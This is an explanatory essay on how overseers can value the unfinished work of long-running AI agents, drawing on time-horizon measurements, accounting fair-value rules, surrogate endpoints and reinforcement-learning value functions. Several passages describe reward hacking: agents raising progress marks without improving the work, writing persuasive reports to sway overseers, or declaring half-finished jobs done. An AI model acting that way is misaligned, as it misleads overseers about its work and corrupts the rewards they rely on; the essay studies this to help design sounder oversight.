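# Judging the progress of long-running AI agents when real outcomes arrive late or never

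## The problem of valuing unfinished work

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, connected to software that lets it act over many steps, such as writing and running code, searching, ordering a laboratory test, reading the result, and trying again. Developers train agents by rewarding good work, and users must decide which work to keep paying for, so both need to judge how well the work has gone. They can wait for the result when a task is short, but when the real result arrives years later or never, they have to value the work without knowing whether it succeeded.

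The overseer, which may be a person, an organisation or another model, makes that judgement and supplies the agent's reward. The state of a task is everything that describes how far it has got at one moment, such as files, results, money and commitments. Resolution is the arrival of the real outcome the task was meant to produce. A mark is the value someone records on a given date for an unfinished state or an unsold asset. The word comes from finance, where accountants have long had to value assets without market prices and have documented rules, audit methods and frauds.

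### How long a task agents can finish

The problem is pressing now because agents have moved quickly from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, put the best model of March 2025 at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and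 harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Twelve working weeks are about 480 hours, a little over four doublings from 27, so the horizon would reach that length in about fifteen months if the trend held. (A horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it succeeds at several times faster than a person would.) The pace is more certain than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

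The kind of task behind the number matters more here. METR's standard tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a program can score at the end. METR points out that most jobs, by contrast, involve other people, draw on knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and produce results that no algorithm can score. It also found that agents perform substantially worse when someone grades their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

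The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did so less well than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

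The 27-hour figure describes work with an answer at the end. It is unclear how far the ability carries over to other work, and there is reason to expect it to carry over badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check correctness and developers can train models using those checks. When success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, the work is hard both to score in a test and to reward in training.

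Even checkable tests get more expensive as their tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if two people attempted each of fifty new 32-hour tasks, the human baselines alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described how the shortage of long tasks had already made estimates imprecise by March 2026. One model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

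In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents do not succeed consistently. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI later reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. People at the company still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and they often have to do so before anyone knows where an idea leads.

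### Outcomes that come soon, late or never

When an agent repairs a fault in a program, the overseer can run the program's tests and see the outcome within minutes, so there is little need to mark the unfinished work. But even a prompt outcome can mislead. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, cites evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a well-known set of software repair tasks, reflects weak tests or leaked training data rather than real repairs.

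Suppose the agent designs a coating that must protect steel outdoors for ten years. The overseer knows roughly when the real result will arrive, and can then compare any interim score with it. But by then the developer will have retired the model that did the work, and the money will be long spent.

For other work, the outcome never arrives. If a ministry asks an agent how much a new fuel tax would cut emissions and parliament then rejects the tax, even an excellent forecast can't be checked against the result. Safeguards can also go untested. If an agent designs a relief valve for pressure surges and no surge occurs in ten years, the owner still can't tell whether the valve would have worked.

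A delayed outcome can also become one that never arrives. If the manufacturer drops the coating after two years, no steel will carry it in year ten. The manufacturer may well drop it because of a low mark, and then there will be no evidence that could have shown the mark was wrong.

### What waiting costs

Even when a real outcome will eventually arrive, waiting for it can be impractical, most clearly in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This takes many scored attempts. If an outcome takes ten years to arrive and the model will be obsolete in one, the score comes too late to train it.

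Even if the final outcome arrived tomorrow, it would be one number for twelve weeks of work and would not show which of several thousand decisions produced it. Chen and colleagues found that, across the research they surveyed, a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps.

Somebody also has to decide at week 4 whether to pay for another eight weeks, and at week 12 whether to build a production line. Whoever makes these decisions is judging whether the project is worth more than the next bill, even if they refuse to put a value on it.

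Errors also accumulate. If each week's work has a 95% chance of being sound, and one unsound week ruins the product, the chance that all twelve weeks are sound is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%. An overseer who catches a bad choice of resin in week 2 loses two weeks of work, but one who doesn't learn of it until the steel rusts loses all the work done since. Several of the failures that Chen and colleagues list for agents on long tasks also take time to show: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, drifts from the goal it was given, or declares a half-finished job done.

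An early mark is not always better than no mark. Training on a badly wrong reward teaches the model something false, which is worse than learning nothing from a run with no reward. If the overseer's marks are poor enough, waiting is better despite the delay.

Overseers have two broad ways of rewarding an agent. Outcome-based supervision rewards it for the result it reaches, while process-based supervision rewards it for steps the overseers judge good, whatever result follows. With the coating, purely outcome-based supervision would reward the agent in year ten if the steel were clean. Process-based supervision might reward it in week 4 for a well-planned weathering test, and the agent would keep that reward even if the coating later peeled. Researchers have compared the two in experiments, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers.

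Rewarding an agent for raising the mark resembles both outcome-based supervision, because the overseer is aiming at the outcome, and process-based supervision, because the overseer relies on judgement before the outcome is known. The agent gets a timely signal about something that matters, provided the judgement is good. Otherwise, it learns to produce work that looks promising.

### Marking to model

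Suppose an investor owns a small ferry company and has no plans to sell it. The investor's accounts must still show what the company is worth at the end of the year. In much of the world, that figure is the company's fair value, which the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines as the price the company would fetch in an orderly sale on the measurement date. The investor must assume a sale on that date even if there is no market for the company.

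The answer's credibility depends on its inputs, which the standard ranks in three levels. A Level 1 input is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market. If the ferry company's shares traded on an exchange, the investor would multiply the share price by the number of shares and, with narrow exceptions, would not adjust the result. A Level 2 input is anything else that outsiders can observe. For example, if similar ferry companies recently sold for eight times their yearly earnings, the investor can apply the same multiple. A Level 3 input is unobservable. If there are no comparable companies, the investor may have to forecast the ferry company's profits from the company's own records, and may rely on that forecast only if no reasonably available information suggests that buyers would assume something different.

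Marking to model means calculating a mark because no market price exists. In an example from the IFRS Foundation, an asset will pay 500, 800 or 900 in one year, with probabilities of 15%, 60% and 25%. The probability-weighted average is 780. A buyer would want a return of 8% for waiting and bearing the risk, so the fair value today is 780 divided by 1.08, or 722.

Although the division is correct, the probabilities may be open to dispute. If the owner becomes more optimistic, decides that the worst case cannot happen, and moves its 15% to the best case, the average rises to 840 and the mark to 778. That is a paper gain of nearly 8%, although only the owner's opinion has changed. This is why the ranking of inputs matters. A valuation takes the level of its lowest-ranked significant input, so a forecast stays at Level 3 even when the owner combines it with an interest rate that anyone can look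 up. The American rules make the same distinction. IASCF's *Summary of SFAS No. 157* distinguishes between market data from sources independent of the company and the company's own assumptions about what the market would assume. Some companies, most famously Enron, have abused the freedom that such assumptions allow.

Much of this carries over to agents. A valuation based on the agent's own account of its progress deserves less trust than one based on the result of a test the agent could not alter, however careful the calculation. But valuing an agent's work differs from accounting in two ways, and both make the overseer's job harder than the accountant's.

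The overseer's mark on an agent's work is better understood as a forecast than as a price, partly because the work usually has no buyer. The investor estimates what other people would pay, and an actual sale may one day show how far off the estimate was. A half-finished coating design is rarely sold, so there is rarely a sale to check its mark against. The overseer also wants to know how likely the work is to succeed and how much success would be worth to this particular organisation, and fair value deliberately leaves out the second part. The investor's intention to keep the ferry company is irrelevant to its mark, whereas the coating design's worth depends largely on whether the manufacturer intends to see it through.

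The comparison with trading is also weak because training puts much more pressure on the mark. A trader who wants a higher valuation has to find an assumption that sounds defensible and get it past colleagues and auditors, perhaps four times a year, with some fear of prison. In training, the developer runs a huge number of attempts, scores each, and pushes the model toward whatever scored well. If one attempt in ten thousand happens to raise the mark without improving the work, training can make the model do it regularly. Obtaining high reward in a way the designer would reject is called reward hacking, and it occurs even in tests with clear criteria. METR searches its evaluation runs for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. A separate evaluation may not expose the problem. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used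 to train agents and the signals used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If they do, an inflated mark would pass the evaluation too.

### The coating project

For example, an agent might spend twelve weeks designing a coating that is meant to last ten years. The overseer values success at 100 and failure at 0, and scores the work at 20 at the start, 35 at week 4, 60 at week 8 and 70 at week 12. The overseer learns the result in year ten, or never if the manufacturer drops the product.

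If we ignore interest and running costs, each mark is the overseer's estimate of the chance of success, in per cent. The estimate rose from 20 at the start to 70 at the end, with half of the gain between week 4 and week 8, even though no steel has yet spent a winter outdoors. The agent may have made real progress, the starting mark may have been too low, or the agent may have become good at writing encouraging reports. We can't tell which from the four marks alone.

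A single outcome would not show whether a mark of 70 was right either, since three in ten coatings correctly marked at 70 will fail. The overseer can learn more from running fifty such projects. If all fifty stood at 70 and the marks were right, about 35 should succeed. If the projects were also independent of one another, a count below 28 or above 42 would occur only about two times in a hundred, and the overseer could fairly conclude that something was wrong with the marks. But the projects are probably not independent. The same model may have designed all fifty coatings, and the same laboratory may have tested them, so one shared mistake could cause a dozen to fail.

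That count won't be available for ten years, and it will leave out every coating the manufacturer has dropped by then. At the end of week 12, the overseer has two hundred marks and no verdicts, but must decide which of the fifty projects to fund and what reward to give the agents that worked on them.

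## Choosing checkpoints and early measurements

At week 12, an overseer can't observe an outcome that arrives in year ten, but can usually measure something sooner and has to decide which early measurements to trust. It is best to decide before the agent starts, because once results come in, the agent and the people paying for it will both find reasons to prefer the measurements that look good.

The overseer first writes down the real outcome and its expected date, specifically enough for a stranger to check. For an agent developing a protective coating, the outcome might be "rust on less than 1% of the surface after ten years on an outdoor rack by the sea" rather than "a durable coating". The overseer also notes what to record if the manufacturer drops the product. The overseer then lists everything someone could observe sooner, such as laboratory results, the coating's condition after a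 few weeks outdoors, the money spent and the agent's reports. For each item, the overseer considers how directly it bears on the outcome and how easily the agent could improve the reading without improving the coating.

The measurements that are hardest for an agent to falsify are often not the most relevant to the outcome. An agent can hardly falsify the project's bank statement, but the statement contains almost no information about rust. A photograph of a panel after a season outdoors is direct evidence about rust, but it is of little use if the agent chose which of forty panels to photograph.

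An overseer can find out how easily an agent could influence a measurement by trying to cheat on it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a programming benchmark. Each task's writer played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grading, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grading wrongly rejected it. The overseer of the coating could send the laboratory a panel with a poor coating applied three times too thick and see whether it passes.

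### Three ranks of evidence

The accounting levels sort the inputs to a valuation by how well outsiders can observe them. An overseer can sort evidence about an agent's work in a similar way.

| Rank | What belongs in it | In the coating project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A result of the same kind as the real outcome, from someone the agent cannot influence | A wear test in which an outside laboratory paints its own panels, leaves them outdoors and counts the rust |
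| 2 | An independent measurement of something that went along with the outcome in past projects | Hours in a salt-spray cabinet before rust appears |
| 3 | Anything that depends on the agent's own account or judgement | The agent's forecast that the coating will last ten years |

An item that does well on one question and badly on the other takes the lower rank. For example, if the agent ran the salt-spray test itself and reported the hours, the result is rank 3 until someone else repeats the test. As in accounting, a mark takes the rank of the weakest input that significantly affects it. If the laboratory results alone would justify a mark of 40 and the agent's forecast raises it to 70, the mark is rank 3.

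The ranks describe the kind of evidence, not the amount. A Level 1 price settles what an asset is worth on the day, because fair value means a price. Rank 1 evidence about the coating settles much less, because at week 12 the outdoor panels have had perhaps ten weeks of weather out of 520.

Some developers already build checks that leave out the agent's own account of its work. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents in which each check reads one piece of work, such as a calculation or a citation, together with the records needed to test it. The agent can't raise its score by rewriting the reasoning around that piece, and missing evidence counts as a failure. The benefit was modest. A small model trained this way answered 60.2% of a set of research questions correctly,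 compared with 57.7% under the standard training method. Passing a check also establishes only the property it tests, so a quotation can match its source word for word and still support the wrong conclusion.

### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

By week 12, most of the useful evidence about the coating is rank 2. A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Using the salt-spray result as a surrogate for the ten-year result requires more justification than a correlation between the two in past projects.

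The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion in 1989. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) formulates it, the treatment must provide no information about the outcome beyond what the surrogate and the starting conditions already contain. Write A for the treatment, S for the surrogate, Y for the outcome and X for the starting conditions. Then

P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X).

In the coating example, A is the choice of resin. If two panels of the same steel lasted equally long in the cabinet, learning that one had the new resin should not change the estimate of how it will look in year ten.

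*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways the criterion can fail. First, the treatment may affect the outcome in a way that doesn't pass through the surrogate. For example, a resin may break down in sunlight, which the cabinet lacks. Second, a hidden factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, careful workshops may clean the steel better, which helps a panel last longer both in the cabinet and outdoors. Long cabinet times in the old records then go with long lives partly because of the cleaning. If a new resin adds hours in the cabinet, the overseer will credit it with years of life that came from clean steel, and the estimate will be too high.

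A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang therefore combined many early measurements into a surrogate index. The analyst takes old cases whose outcomes are known and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the early measurements:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst then runs a new experiment, takes the same early measurements, and uses the model to predict each case's outcome. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for cases with the treatment minus the average for cases without it.

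The calculation needs three assumptions. First, treated and untreated cases in the new experiment must not differ systematically in anything else that affects the results, which random assignment can ensure. Second, Prentice's criterion must hold for the early measurements taken together, which becomes more plausible as the analyst adds more of them. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old cases. Statisticians call this third assumption comparability, and it is probably the hardest to defend for agents. The chemists who developed the old coatings used the salt cabinet as an occasional check, whereas an agent may have adjusted its formula through hundreds of attempts until the coating survived the cabinet. The old records contain no coatings developed that way.

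The index can work well in a favourable setting. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the treatment effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the one estimated from actual revenue. Choosing treatments to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so the gain came from learning which early signs predicted later revenue. But the customers had no incentive to raise the index, and the researchers could wait 18 months to check it.

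People also use the term "surrogate index" loosely. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, found that practitioners apply it to any function of short-run effects that they treat as a long-run estimate. The simplest such function multiplies a short-run effect by a conversion factor, as an overseer would do by counting the rust after ten weeks outdoors and multiplying by 52.

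### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

A treatment can improve a surrogate but harm the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. For example, a change to a website might get people to use it more this month but make more of them leave within the year. The paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 panels with an old resin and 100 with a new one, then leaves them all outdoors for ten years.

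| | Passed the cabinet test | Passed, and sound in year ten | Failed the cabinet test | Failed, but sound in year ten | All sound panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old resin | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| New resin | 90 | 36 | 10 | 1 | 37 |

With the old resin, 80% of the panels that passed and 20% of those that failed were sound in year ten. An overseer who applied those rates to the new resin in week 12 would expect 90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 74 sound panels. The actual number is 37, fewer than the old resin's 50. The new resin keeps out salt water very well but turns brittle in sunlight.

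Passing the cabinet test is a good sign for either resin. With the old resin, 80% of panels that pass do well, compared with 20% of those that fail. With the new resin, the figures are 40% and 10%. The test fails Prentice's criterion because the resin still matters once the cabinet result is known. A panel that passes is half as likely to do well with the new resin as with the old. More cabinet testing would not reveal this. Panels left outdoors might, if the brittleness shows early enough, which is a reason to keep a few on the rack even when the laboratory result looks decisive.

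### Cancer drugs approved on early measurements

Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades, and researchers have since studied the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition on the basis of a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". *Overcoming the challenges of drug development in platinum-resistant ovarian cancer* explains that cancer researchers use this route because showing that patients live longer takes more patients and more years. Tumour shrinkage shows sooner and doesn't require a comparison group, so the share of patients whose tumours respond has become the most common surrogate for these approvals. The FDA then requires confirmatory trials.

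*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, a retrospective observational study, followed 90 indications (a drug paired with a particular cancer) that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 27 had evidence that patients lived longer, 30 had no such evidence, and the answer was still unknown for 33. The success rate is 30%, or 47% if we leave out the unknowns. Officially, 51 of the 90 approvals were "verified", so at least 24 reached that status without evidence of longer survival.

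Other counts are similar or lower, but they cover many of the same drugs, so they add less evidence than independent studies would. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 confirmatory trials for approvals from 1992 to 2022, and 34 showed a significant survival benefit. An older count in *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* found improved survival for 19 of 87 indications still on the market.

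The other drugs may still have helped patients. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which can hide a real difference in survival. A drug can also improve patients' lives without extending them. Of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported quality of life, 14 found a significant benefit. The counts also include only drugs that did well on the surrogate, so nobody can calculate from them how well the surrogate separates good drugs from bad ones.

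The confirmatory trials may worry an overseer more. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs with accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial again used a surrogate as its main measure. A second surrogate can show that the first result was a fluke, but if both miss the same harm, the drug will pass both times. The overseer of the coating would make this mistake by using a humidity cabinet to confirm a salt-spray result, since neither test includes sunlight.

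### Code that passes its tests

In programming, a surrogate can be checked in days instead of years. Automatic tests are a convenient surrogate for the quality of a repair to a program, and the program's maintainers can review the same repair and decide whether they would accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 repairs written by AI models, without being told who or what had written each one. METR sent them only repairs that had passed the automatic tests, and counted those that failed as rejected.

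Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR counted that rate as a full score. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

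The study has limits that matter here. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human programmer would have. The newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025. METR also found that scores from maintainers were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this evidence weak. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year and is not statistically significant.

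METR's list of informal research updates, *Notes*, includes no repeat of the study with newer models up to mid-November 2026. The closest comparison is FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, for which maintainers wrote acceptance criteria for 150 tasks from their own projects. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and the tasks differ from METR's, so the two results do not form a trend.

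Maintainers' reports are mixed. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) wrote that AI fixes had gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) still saw plenty of AI code that was "correct" but solved the wrong problem or treated a symptom. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests can also make the opposite error and reject valid solutions, because programmers often write tests to validate one particular change.

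A maintainer's acceptance is better evidence than a passed test, but it is still a surrogate for working code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' repairs intended to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. Most of the tests that came with accepted repairs also passed on the original code, so passing them was no evidence that the repair worked. FrontierCode guards against this by running the agent's tests on the original code and requiring them to fail. The overseer of the coating can do the same by putting a panel with a known bad coating in the cabinet and rejecting the test if that panel passes.

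### Unsold stock

The overseer has to decide what the score should measure, as well as which evidence to use. For example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email and set the prices. Its score was its net worth at the end, which counted the cash it held, the cash still in the machine, and any unsold goods at the wholesale price it had paid.

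Under that rule, buying stock never lowers the score. In one run, an agent ordered 60 cans of an energy drink at $1.95 each. The order moved $117 from cash to inventory, where it counts toward the score even if nobody ever buys a can. In the run with the highest net worth, the agent accumulated more and more products and kept ordering new ones when it could have refilled the machine from storage. A different run was the only one to end with more cash than the initial $500. Backlund and Petersson interpret the stockpiling as a sign of mismanagement, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to exploit the scoring. But a developer who trained agents on this score would reward them for holding unsold stock.

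The second version of the test scores agents only on their money balance at the end of the simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Unsold goods now count for nothing, which removes the incentive to hoard. This rule is sensible for a final score but would work poorly for an interim one, because an agent that filled its shelves in June for a busy July would look worse on 30 June than one that had let its machine run empty. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them.

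### Cost, milestones or expected outcome

The original Vending-Bench rule values unfinished business at cost. An overseer can also give partial credit for milestones, or estimate the expected outcome, as with the marks of 20, 35, 60 and 70 for the coating. The three methods can give similar values while a project goes well. To see how they differ, suppose the coating project costs 2 a week, where success is worth 100. The overseer gives 20 for a finished formula in week 4 and another 30 for a passed salt-spray test in week 8. In week 9, the coating peels off the outdoor panels.

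| | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 9, after the peeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At cost | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Milestones reached | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected outcome | 35 | 60 | 10 |

Cost is easy to verify from invoices and shows how much money is at stake. But it is almost worthless as a measure of progress, because a failing project costs as much per week as a good one. In the example, the mark at cost goes up in the week the coating fails.

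Milestones are a better guide if someone other than the agent confirms them. They also help distinguish a failed attempt that got most of the way from one that got nowhere, which a single verdict at the end cannot do. It is difficult to decide how many points each milestone should get. The chemistry gives no basis for awarding 30 points for passing a salt-spray test, and an agent that gets 30 points for it will look for the shortest way to pass, regardless of how that affects corrosion in year ten.

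Designers also disagree about whether an agent should keep its partial credit when the whole job fails. Xu and colleagues let the agent keep its reward for intermediate work that passed a check, even if the final answer was wrong. FrontierCode gives zero unless the solution meets every requirement that a maintainer would insist on, and only then adds points for quality. Keeping the credit gives a learning agent more feedback, but it also lets the agent collect points for a product that no one can use. To prevent this with the coating, the overseer could have made "no peeling outdoors" an essential requirement, which would have reduced the milestone mark to zero in week 9.

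The manufacturer needs the expected outcome to decide whether to pay for week 10. It accounts for the peeling without a special rule, and it can also rise on good news that no one listed as a milestone. Its weakness is that it has to be judged rather than measured. Two honest overseers with the same laboratory results might say 45 and 70, and an agent that writes persuasive reports can sway either of them. So it makes sense to record the expected outcome together with the rank of the evidence behind it, the cost and the confirmed milestones. If the expected outcome rises for a month while no milestone is reached and the only new evidence is rank 3, the overseer should find out why before paying for more work.

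## Estimating the value of an unfinished state

Reinforcement learning researchers also have to estimate an expected outcome when the only reward arrives at the end of a long run. They define this quantity exactly and have several methods for estimating it, which need different data and go wrong in different ways.

### The value function

A value function gives the expected future reward from a given state under a given way of acting. Researchers call the way of acting a policy and write it π. The value of state s is

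V^π(s) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the value is simply the expected final reward, which is the form that *Hista and Numca* (2026) gives for language models.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the expected reward from the probability that the task succeeds. The two can differ, because an agent may collect many small rewards on a task it will probably fail. For the coating they are the same, so a value of 60 means a 60% chance of success.

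A correct mark is the expected outcome given what the overseer knows now. Suppose success counts as 100 and failure as 0, the chance of success is 60%, and the overseer's penalty is the square of the difference between the mark and the outcome. A mark of 60 gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400, while a mark of 50 or 70 gives 2,500. Any other mark adds the square of its distance from 60 to the average penalty, so 60 gives the lowest.

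### Why correct marks form a martingale

A martingale is a series of estimates whose expected next value always equals its present value. Correct marks have this property. Write Y for the outcome, Fₜ for everything the overseer knows in week t, and Mₜ = E[Y | Fₜ] for the mark. Then

E[Mₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = E[E[Y | Fₜ₊₁] | Fₜ] = E[Y | Fₜ] = Mₜ.

The middle step holds because this week's expectation equals the average of the expectations the overseer might have next week, as long as the overseer forgets nothing in between.

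For example, the coating's mark is 60 in week 8. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the outdoor panels will peel in week 9, which would cut the mark to 10. If x is the mark when they don't peel, then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8x must equal 60, so x is 72.5. A week without peeling should therefore raise the mark by 12.5 points. If an overseer would instead leave it at 60 because "nothing has changed", the expected mark for week 9 is 50, so the 60 in week 8 is too high.

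So nobody should be able to predict which way a correct mark will move. If the overseer expects good news next month, the mark should already reflect that expectation. A single project's mark can still rise from 20 to 70 if the project gets a run of good news. A steady rise in marks across many projects is more suspicious, and the overseer can check for one before any outcome arrives.

The agent's own choices are part of this average. Let Q(s, a) be the expected outcome once the agent has committed to action a in state s. With no reward along the way and γ equal to 1, the change in value from s to the next state s′ has two parts:

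V(s′) − V(s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + [V(s′) − Q(s, a)].

The first bracket, called the advantage, is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average. The second is luck. If the agent adds a stabiliser that lifts the expected outcome from 60 to 66, and a test then goes badly and the mark falls to 58, the advantage was +6 and the luck was −8. An overseer who rewarded the overall change in the mark, −2, would penalise the agent for a good decision. Luck averages out over many runs, but it can't in a project that happens only once.

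### The value depends on who continues

The same files and panels can have several correct values, because the value depends on π, the policy that continues the work. An agent might keep its notes in a shorthand that only it can follow. The coating might then be worth 60 if that agent carries on and 35 if a cheaper model takes over. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, makes the same point about partly written answers. The expected score depends on what the model will write next, so it does not measure the quality of the unfinished text alone.

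*TPPO* (2026) notes that a model trained to predict an agent's success estimates the success of the agent that produced the data, so the correct value of an unfinished state changes each time the developer updates the agent during training. An estimate from last month may be wrong this month even if the project hasn't changed.

The overseer can also judge a step by a different agent's chance of success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that scores a step partly by how much it raises that chance for a separate reference agent. One reason is that a very strong agent might recover from almost any step, so its own success rate would barely distinguish good steps from bad ones.

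A complete mark for the coating would be "60, if the same agent finishes the design and the manufacturer pays for all twelve weeks". Without the second condition, the mark would partly be a forecast of whether the manufacturer will pay for all twelve weeks, so the manufacturer couldn't sensibly use it to make that decision.

### Running many continuations

The most direct way to estimate the value of an unfinished state is the Monte Carlo method. The overseer saves the state, runs many copies of the agent from it until they finish the job, and scores each result. The average score is the estimate.

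Suppose the overseer runs 30 continuations of the coating project from week 8. In each, a copy of the agent works through the last four weeks with a simulated laboratory, and a computer model then simulates ten years of corrosion on the coating. If 18 of the 30 coatings survive, the mark is 18/30, or 60%.

Chance alone could have produced 15 or 21. A single success-or-failure result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), a quantity that Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, also use to decide where to run more continuations. The standard error of the average is

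√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points. A rough 95% interval runs from 42 to 78. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations, so 120 would bring it to about 4.5 points and 3,000 to about 0.9.

All of this describes how well the overseer knows the success rate *in the simulator*. Suppose the corrosion model leaves out sunlight, and the real chance of success is 40%. More simulations would bring the estimate closer to 60, the simulator's own answer, and no closer to 40. The expected squared error is the square of the simulator's error plus the variance from sampling:

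| Continuations | Simulator error, squared | Sampling variance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 400 | 80 | 21.9 points |
| 3,000 | 400 | 0.8 | 20.0 points |

A hundred times more computing reduces the typical error from 22 points to 20. The overseer may also be worse informed in practice, because an interval of 58 to 62 looks much more trustworthy than one of 42 to 78. The overseer has to compare the simulator with real panels to find the missing sunlight.

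Continuations are also expensive. Thirty copies that each do four weeks of work add up to 120 weeks, ten times the length of the project, for one mark. Jiang and colleagues reduce the cost by combining continuations with a critic, which is a model trained to predict value from a description of the state. If the critic predicts V and n continuations average G, their estimate is

(κV + nG)/(κ + n),

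where κ says how many continuations the critic's opinion is worth. They set it to 1. If the critic says 80 and four continuations average 50, the estimate is (80 + 200)/5 = 56. Each further continuation then goes to the state where it should reduce the error most.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, a small model trained this way answered 55.4% correctly, against 48.2% for the better of two methods that used no critic. The choice of states seems to matter, since on a set of legal reasoning tasks, spreading the continuations across states at random gave 52.7%, while choosing the states gave 56.5%. With a larger model on the legal tasks, the lead over the standard method fell to 2 points, and the 90% confidence interval included zero.

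### Learning each estimate from the next

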